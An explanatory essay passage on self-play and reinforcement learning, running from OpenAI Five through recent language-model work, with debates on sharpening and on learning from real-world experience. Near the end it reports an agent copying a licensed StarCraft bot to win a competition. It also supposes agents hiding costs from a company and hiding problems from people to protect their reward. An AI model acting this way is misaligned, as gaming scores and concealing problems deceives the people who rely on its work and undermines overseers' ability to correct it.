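The proposer earns 0.875 for a task the solver completes in one of eight attempts, 0.5 for one it completes in half of them, and nothing for one that is impossible or always solved. This gives the proposer an incentive to find tasks at the edge of the solver's ability, which is also the difficulty an evenly matched opponent would provide.

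The researchers gave the system only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and programming. The best comparable model trained on human-written questions scored 48.6. The gains depended on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written questions. This suggests that the method relies on what the model learned from earlier reading and does not supply all of its own knowledge.

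The closest equivalent to OpenAI Five's training is *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model was rewarded only for the result of each game. Instead of PPO, *SPIRAL* used REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method, and subtracted from each result the average for that side of that game. This corrected for advantages such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Without the correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 steps.

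Liu and colleagues then tested the model on mathematics and general reasoning, which it had not practised. Self-play raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Training against fixed opponents also worked less well than self-play, because the model learned to exploit them.

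But Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, almost as much as all three games together. The model could not have learned algebra from a three-card game, so it probably already had most of the mathematical knowledge and learned from the games to reason more carefully or to present its answers better.

Self-play has also had trouble producing lasting improvement in language models. R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains one copy of a model to write questions and a second to answer them. It has no outside check and treats the most common answer as correct, so it can reinforce an error that the model makes consistently. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds. *G-Zero* (2026) tries to extend self-play to open-ended tasks, which may have no single right answer to vote for. One model proposes tasks, and the training signal comes from how much a hint changes the other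 model's response. This avoids relying on another model as a judge, but a large change is not always an improvement.

Compared with a game, these systems most obviously lack a reliable check. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) says language tasks often have neither a well-defined environment nor a dependable automatic test, and it considers fully self-driven improvement an open problem. In September 2026, Schulman told Patel that new models still run into bottlenecks where their judgment is worse or where they "can't check themselves well enough".

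### Starting from nothing

All these systems begin with a model trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that stage as well. They started with two randomly initialized networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time.

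To lead the generator to useful programs, the researchers rewarded programs whose output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had been moving during the second half of training so far. A program the learner has mastered produces almost no push, and random output produces a push in no consistent direction, so both receive little reward. Rewarding output that is hard to predict does not work, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and contain nothing to learn.

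They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error L fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E, A and α are constants fitted for each kind of data. Learning from programs drawn from a fixed distribution improved these predictions much more slowly, so adapting the programs to the learner made a real difference. The researchers did use some text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to adjust the network's parameters.

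This is the closest language modelling has come to OpenAI Five's random start, but the result is much more limited. The learner got better at predicting general patterns such as repetition. It could not learn what an English word refers to or when a war began, because those facts come from people and the world, and self-generated programs are unlikely to contain them. Self-play cannot supply such facts, just as it cannot supply the direction in which people walk around a kitchen.

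| System | Starting network | Source of the training tasks | What judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | random | Dota 2 and self-play | the game, plus rewards that people designed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | pretrained on human text | mostly questions that people wrote | answer keys and test cases |
| Absolute Zero | pretrained on human text | the model itself | Python |
| SPIRAL | pretrained on human text | three simple games and self-play | the rules of the games |
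| Self-Play Pretraining | random | a second network | the learner's own progress |

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

OpenAI Five had no skill when training began, so all the skill it gained must have come from reinforcement learning. A pretrained language model can already solve some difficult problems given enough attempts, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning harder to interpret. The training might teach the model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its best existing ones more often, which researchers call sharpening.

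Researchers distinguish the two using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes how often the model solves each as follows.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the original model is better with 128 because it occasionally solves problem B, which the trained model never solves.

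*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models trained on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

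A model can also reach the right number by luck if it guesses often enough, so the researchers read the original model's working for the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model had reached the right answer on 25 of them, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid solution. PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

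GRPO's formula helps explain sharpening. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, and it learns nothing about that problem from the other groups. A model usually gets no reward on a mathematics problem until the whole answer is right. OpenAI Five could also learn only from actions it had tried, but it received rewards for gold and towers on the way to a win, so small improvements could accumulate into strategies that its first version would never have produced.

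Later results show that sharpening is common but not inevitable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a model still in pretraining. When the model had first been trained to imitate correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened it. Prior imitation cannot fully explain sharpening, because it also occurred in Yue and colleagues' mathematics models, which had no such training. The results may differ because Yue and colleagues started from models that had finished pretraining, or because they allowed many more attempts.

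The order of the training problems may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its original version.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before reinforcement learning and solved after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from short training came from correct answer formatting, while longer training also improved reasoning modestly. School problems are easy for current models, so they are not the best test for new abilities.

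The disagreement continued into late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) describes "a live argument in the field" and sides with the sharpening view. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is small, equivalent to one problem on a 30-problem test, the size of a year's AIME. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, from the same month, treats sharpening as something developers can adjust by training the model to succeed at least once in k attempts instead of on every attempt. It also cautions that better scores over many attempts do not prove that training gave a model new strategies, since the original model might have found them with still more attempts.

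Most of this evidence comes from small open models and problems with known answers, but the strongest systems can now go beyond anything in their training text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its reasoning models, reports that the effort used 10,000 AI agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

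No human text contained that solution, so starting from a pretrained model does not limit a system to what people already know. But this does not show what reinforcement learning contributed. Brown attributes much of the progress of reasoning models to longer thinking, and describes running many agents as a way to do more of it in parallel. With that much computation, a system could succeed by finding and combining ideas that a single attempt would rarely produce. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same agents, tools and number of tokens, and compare the results.

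## Do the results extend to open-ended planning in the real world?

The quality of a business plan becomes clear only after people have carried it out, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof quickly. OpenAI hoped from the start that its Dota 2 work would help with problems like business planning. In June 2018, it argued that complex video games begin to capture "the messiness and continuous nature of the real world", and wrote that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its use on real-world tasks.

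Two days after the OG match, OpenAI acknowledged that its algorithms could be impractical outside games and simulations because they needed so much experience. It offered the robot hand as a partial answer and named learning from less experience as a next challenge. Packt Hub (2019) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was now concentrating on making AI work in less perfect simulators.

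### The case for learning from experience

Six years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued more fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that such methods will reach the real world. They predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

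Silver and Sutton place Dota 2 in an earlier "era of simulation", along with Go, StarCraft II and the Rubik's cube hand, and concede that the agents of that era "did not leap the gap" to reality. Those agents solved closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define. Language models then achieved the breadth that the earlier agents lacked but, in Silver and Sutton's view, lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

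Silver and Sutton's central argument is that an agent can learn things experts fail to appreciate if it is judged by the consequences of its actions. Suppose an agent invents a cake recipe. An expert who rates it on paper may reject an unusual idea that would have tasted good, and the agent can't learn from that rating that the idea works. It can if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this report a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of what the agent did. Other examples are exam results, heart rates, costs and profits.

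They illustrate the argument with AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is therefore evidence that experience can make up most of an agent's training, but not that an agent can start from random parameters.

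Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to start without human data. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to learn everything from the consequences of its actions, "in a world built to teach it". According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired three researchers who had worked on AlphaStar, including Wojciech Czarnecki, whose spinning-top study examined when self-play makes progress.

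In July 2026, Sutton announced Oak Lab, which he founded with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. They also consider synthetic data a big mistake. Sutton and his co-author on the manifesto thus seem to disagree about whether an artificial world, like the one OpenAI Five trained in, is a good place to learn.

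Sutton's proposed design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would also add back the hierarchy that OpenAI Five did without. The agent would set itself subproblems, learn an option to solve each one, and plan in large steps instead of single actions. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports a speech in which Sutton said a model of the world should predict such things as whether accepting a job would make someone happy. Sutton admitted that nobody can build OaK yet, and that human-level general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

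IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports a test result, which is better evidence of what works than money or designs. Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had found for itself, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model had not trained on the test's tasks. A terminal is easy to explore, though, because a computer can restore it to its original state in seconds.

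### The doubts

On the day OpenAI Five beat OG, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, congratulated OpenAI in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduces, but hesitated to conclude much about general intelligence. Zittrain wrote that bounded games in which a system can play itself for 45,000 years are "quite different from acting out in the world".

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was cautious too. He compared the program to an insect, because training on an evolutionary timescale had given it instincts that could handle even unexpected events, but it could not quickly learn new skills. Its training took ten months, and a company facing a new kind of competitor would need to adapt faster than that.

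The restrictions on the game are another reason to doubt that the results extend to real-world planning. In 2018, a strong amateur player commented in *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot* that the restrictions seemed to avoid much of Dota's long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the enemy team. OpenAI later added a draft, but a separate search program picked the heroes, and scripts still chose the items in the match against OG. The network therefore had little control over the decisions most like a company's strategy. Marcus's criticism that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in much of what it needed also applies more strongly outside games, where nobody can give an agent a complete set of rules.

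Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), and he included OpenAI's early work in that judgement. He had wanted something more like an accountant and didn't see how games would lead there.

But Karpathy's own alternative at OpenAI, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, also failed. It earned rewards too rarely to learn anything. Researchers now train computer-using agents with more success, and they start from a language model. The two efforts are nearly a before-and-after comparison on the same task, although computers and algorithms also improved in between. Karpathy concluded that a network first needs the representations it gets from pretraining.

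Pretraining on human text gives a model both knowledge and general methods for solving problems. Karpathy suspected that models rely too much on the knowledge and therefore do worse on tasks unlike anything on the internet. Silver and Sutton have a similar worry, but they would address it by having models learn from experience, while Karpathy would try to remove some of the knowledge after pretraining.

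### Five things that Dota 2 supplied

The disagreement is easier to judge by comparing Dota 2 with a specific open-ended task, such as running a company.

| What helped training | In Dota 2 | In running a company | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast simulator that can restart | Many thousands of games at once | One history, in real time | Learned models of the world |
| A clear score | The game declared a winner | Many goals, some of them years away | Measured results plus people's feedback |
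| An opponent that improved with the agent | A copy of the agent | Skilled rivals, and customers who are not opponents | Tasks of increasing difficulty |
| A fixed set of actions | At most 30 types at a time | No complete list | Text, code and computer controls |
| Cheap failure | A lost game cost computing time | Lost money, jobs or trust | Isolated copies and human approval |

The simulator mattered most for the amount of experience. A year has about 525,960 minutes, so if each game lasted 45 minutes, OpenAI Five's training came to

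45,000 × 525,960 / 45 ≈ 526 million games

Suppose a company gets one clear result per quarter. The table shows how long it would need to collect as many results as three training runs did.

| Training run | Complete attempts | Years for one company | Years for 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 526 million games | 131 million | 131,000 |
| Rerun, by day 42 | 84 million games | 21 million | 21,000 |
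| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million answers | 1.3 million | 1,300 |

R1-Zero needed about a hundredth as many attempts as OpenAI Five. This fits the view that pretraining replaces a great deal of practice, although answering an exam question is also much simpler than winning a game of Dota 2. Even if a single company got a clear result every day instead of every quarter, it would need about 14,500 years to match R1-Zero's total of 5.3 million.

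Counting time instead of results gives a less extreme answer. A thousand companies could gather 45,000 years of experience in 45 years. Hilton and colleagues estimated that people need 100 to 1,000 times less practice than agents to learn one-on-one Dota. With the same advantage, an agent at a single company would need 45 to 450 years. Better algorithms could therefore greatly reduce the practice required, but an agent that starts from nothing would still need far more than a real company can offer.

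Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent learn a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions, so it can test plans without carrying them out. But errors in the predictions accumulate. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step forecast is entirely right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is entirely right 90% of the time. Many errors would not ruin a plan, and the agent could correct the model as new results arrived. But the model would be least reliable for plans that nobody has tried, where practice would be most useful. OpenAI's robot hand coped with an imperfect simulator because engineers know how blocks and friction behave and could vary the numbers they were unsure of, but nobody has comparable equations for how customers behave.

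A company's score is also harder to define. Suppose that skipping maintenance adds $2 million to this quarter's profit but costs $1 million in each of the next five quarters. With a discount factor of 0.5 per quarter, the later costs come to

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ $0.97 million

and skipping maintenance looks like a good decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, the costs come to $3.69 million and it looks like a bad one. Someone has to choose that number, and also decide how much the safety of the staff should count against profit. In Dota 2, the game settled what counted as winning, although OpenAI still had to choose the discount factor and the intermediate rewards.

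Silver and Sutton propose that a second neural network calculate the reward from many measurements, depending on what the user wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The system would then adjust how it combines these measurements to increase the user's satisfaction. They hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning this way.

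Self-play gave OpenAI Five an evenly matched opponent, whereas a new company faces rivals that already know their business. A company can also gain when its customers and suppliers gain, so the guarantees for zero-sum games do not apply to much of its work. Developers can replace the improving opponent with tasks that grow longer or harder, or have a model invent tasks at the edge of its ability, as Absolute Zero did for programming, but they still have to find a way to check the results.

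The fixed set of actions looks like the easiest condition to replace. Contracts, programs and instructions to staff are all text, so an agent can do most office work with a keyboard's small set of keys. But an agent that starts by typing at random almost never produces anything useful, which is why Karpathy's web agent became practical only after language models existed.

In each of those 526 million games of Dota 2, one team lost without lasting harm, so the agent could keep trying actions of uncertain value. Suppose a company's agent did the same, and each experiment had a 1% chance of bankrupting the company. The chance of surviving n experiments would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 experiments and 0.7% for 500. Developers can reduce the danger by having the agent practise on isolated copies of real systems, or by requiring a person to approve its riskier actions. But approval slows learning,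 and a small trial may not show what would happen if the whole company changed.

### What long software tasks add

General AI agents have made rapid progress on long tasks despite these difficulties. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The research group METR measures this kind of progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks that an agent completes half the time. It defines length by how long a task takes a human expert, so this horizon is unrelated to the one that OpenAI calculated from the discount factor. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the leading model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would have grown in the 20 months to November 2026 to

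50 × 2^(20/7) ≈ 360 minutes

or about six hours. Agents that often finish a full day's work have therefore at least kept up with the earlier trend.

This progress supports part of OpenAI's 2018 claim, because developers did not need an algorithm with a built-in hierarchy to train agents for long tasks. An agent that writes itself a plan and follows it does, however, get some of the benefit of a hierarchy. The agents also learned from human text before they practised through reinforcement learning, so the evidence favours Karpathy's starting point over random parameters.

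Success at software work is weaker evidence about running a company, because software has most of what made Dota 2 suitable for training. An agent can work on a copy of a program, run automatic tests, and undo its changes if they fail. Software has no opponent that improves along with the agent, but developers can collect tasks of every length. An agent could become excellent at such work and still be poor at judging which product to build, because the results of that decision might take years to appear.

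Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described this possibility in the September 2026 discussion with Patel when asked what could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. He imagined systems that excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but are held back elsewhere by a persistent gap between simulation and reality. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new situations. Researchers could test how far these skills carry over by training agents only on tasks that can be checked quickly, then comparing them with their earlier versions on projects whose results take months to arrive.

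### When the score misses the goal

A StarCraft competition in October 2026 shows both how general the new agents are and what can go wrong when they pursue a score. In StarSkirmish, each language model has an hour to write a C++ program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, whereas OpenAI Five trained on Dota 2 for ten months. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), the programs must play the Protoss, one of the game's three races, on one of three maps. Some programs written by people also compete.

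Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes Kotaku's report that when Astra was struggling, its entry downloaded and used Stardust, a strong Protoss program that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen released in 2020. Kai McPheeters, who runs the event, removed the copied code and let Astra continue.

IT之家 reports that McPheeters said a few hours later that the repaired program could beat top entrants. But Slashdot quotes a later post in which McPheeters said Astra could not avoid losing a thousand games to none. Both claims could be true if the thousand games were against one particular opponent.

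Copying one of the best available programs is an excellent solution if only wins count, but it defeats the purpose of the event, which is to find out how well the models can write their own. It also appears to break the licence for bmnielsen's *Stardust*, which does not allow modified versions in StarCraft AI competitions without written consent. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, considered the incident harmless in itself but part of a pattern, and recalled an earlier OpenAI program that used glitches to finish levels of Sonic the Hedgehog faster.

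The incident shows that an agent with internet access has many more ways to raise its score than OpenAI Five had. OpenAI Five also had an imperfect reward, but could respond to it only with moves that the game allowed. The incident does not show that reinforcement learning caused the copying, because nobody compared Astra with a version trained without reinforcement learning. A system that learned only from self-play could not have cheated in this way, since it would have had no human program to copy.

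Even rare cheating would matter for an agent that works unattended. Suppose an agent had a 0.5% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A reviewer may find a problem in software the next day, but an agent that raised a company's reported profits by hiding costs might earn rewards for years before anyone noticed.

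### Strategies that nobody expected

People may find it harder to foresee the strategies of an agent that learned without human examples. The penalty that kept the Diplomacy program Diplodocus close to human play shows why. Suppose people choose plan A half the time and plan B once in a million. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the agent will choose both equally often only when B's expected reward is higher by

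λ · ln(0.5/0.000001) ≈ 13.1λ

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the required advantage is 1.31, which no plan can have. If λ is 0.01, an advantage of 0.13 is enough. An agent that starts from random parameters and trains without the penalty may adopt a plan that people would almost never consider.

Unexpected strategies were part of the appeal in Dota 2, and at worst they lost a game. A manager approving a company's plan needs to understand it and anticipate its side effects. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They add that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in.

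Silver and Sutton reply that imitation has its own faults, because an agent that learns from people also learns their mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People improved on those ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent must do the same. Human text also contains many examples of lying and cheating. Imitation can therefore make an agent's behaviour more familiar without making it more honest or accurate.

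A model that starts from human text can also end up behaving in unfamiliar ways. Reinforcement learning can move it far from its original behaviour, especially if developers weaken the penalty for departing from it. The two approaches therefore differ in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how much training follows the imitation.

Silver and Sutton also expect people to be able to correct a bad reward gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent told to maximise paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that. This depends on people noticing the problem in time. If the agent's reward falls whenever people express concern, the agent could also get more reward by hiding the problem from them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their proposal does not guarantee perfect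 alignment.

They see the slowness of the real world as another safeguard. Even if AI designs a new drug, the trials still take time, and similar delays may limit how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. These delays would matter much less for an agent that did most of its learning in simulation, as OpenAI Five did by playing about 250 years of Dota 2 a day.
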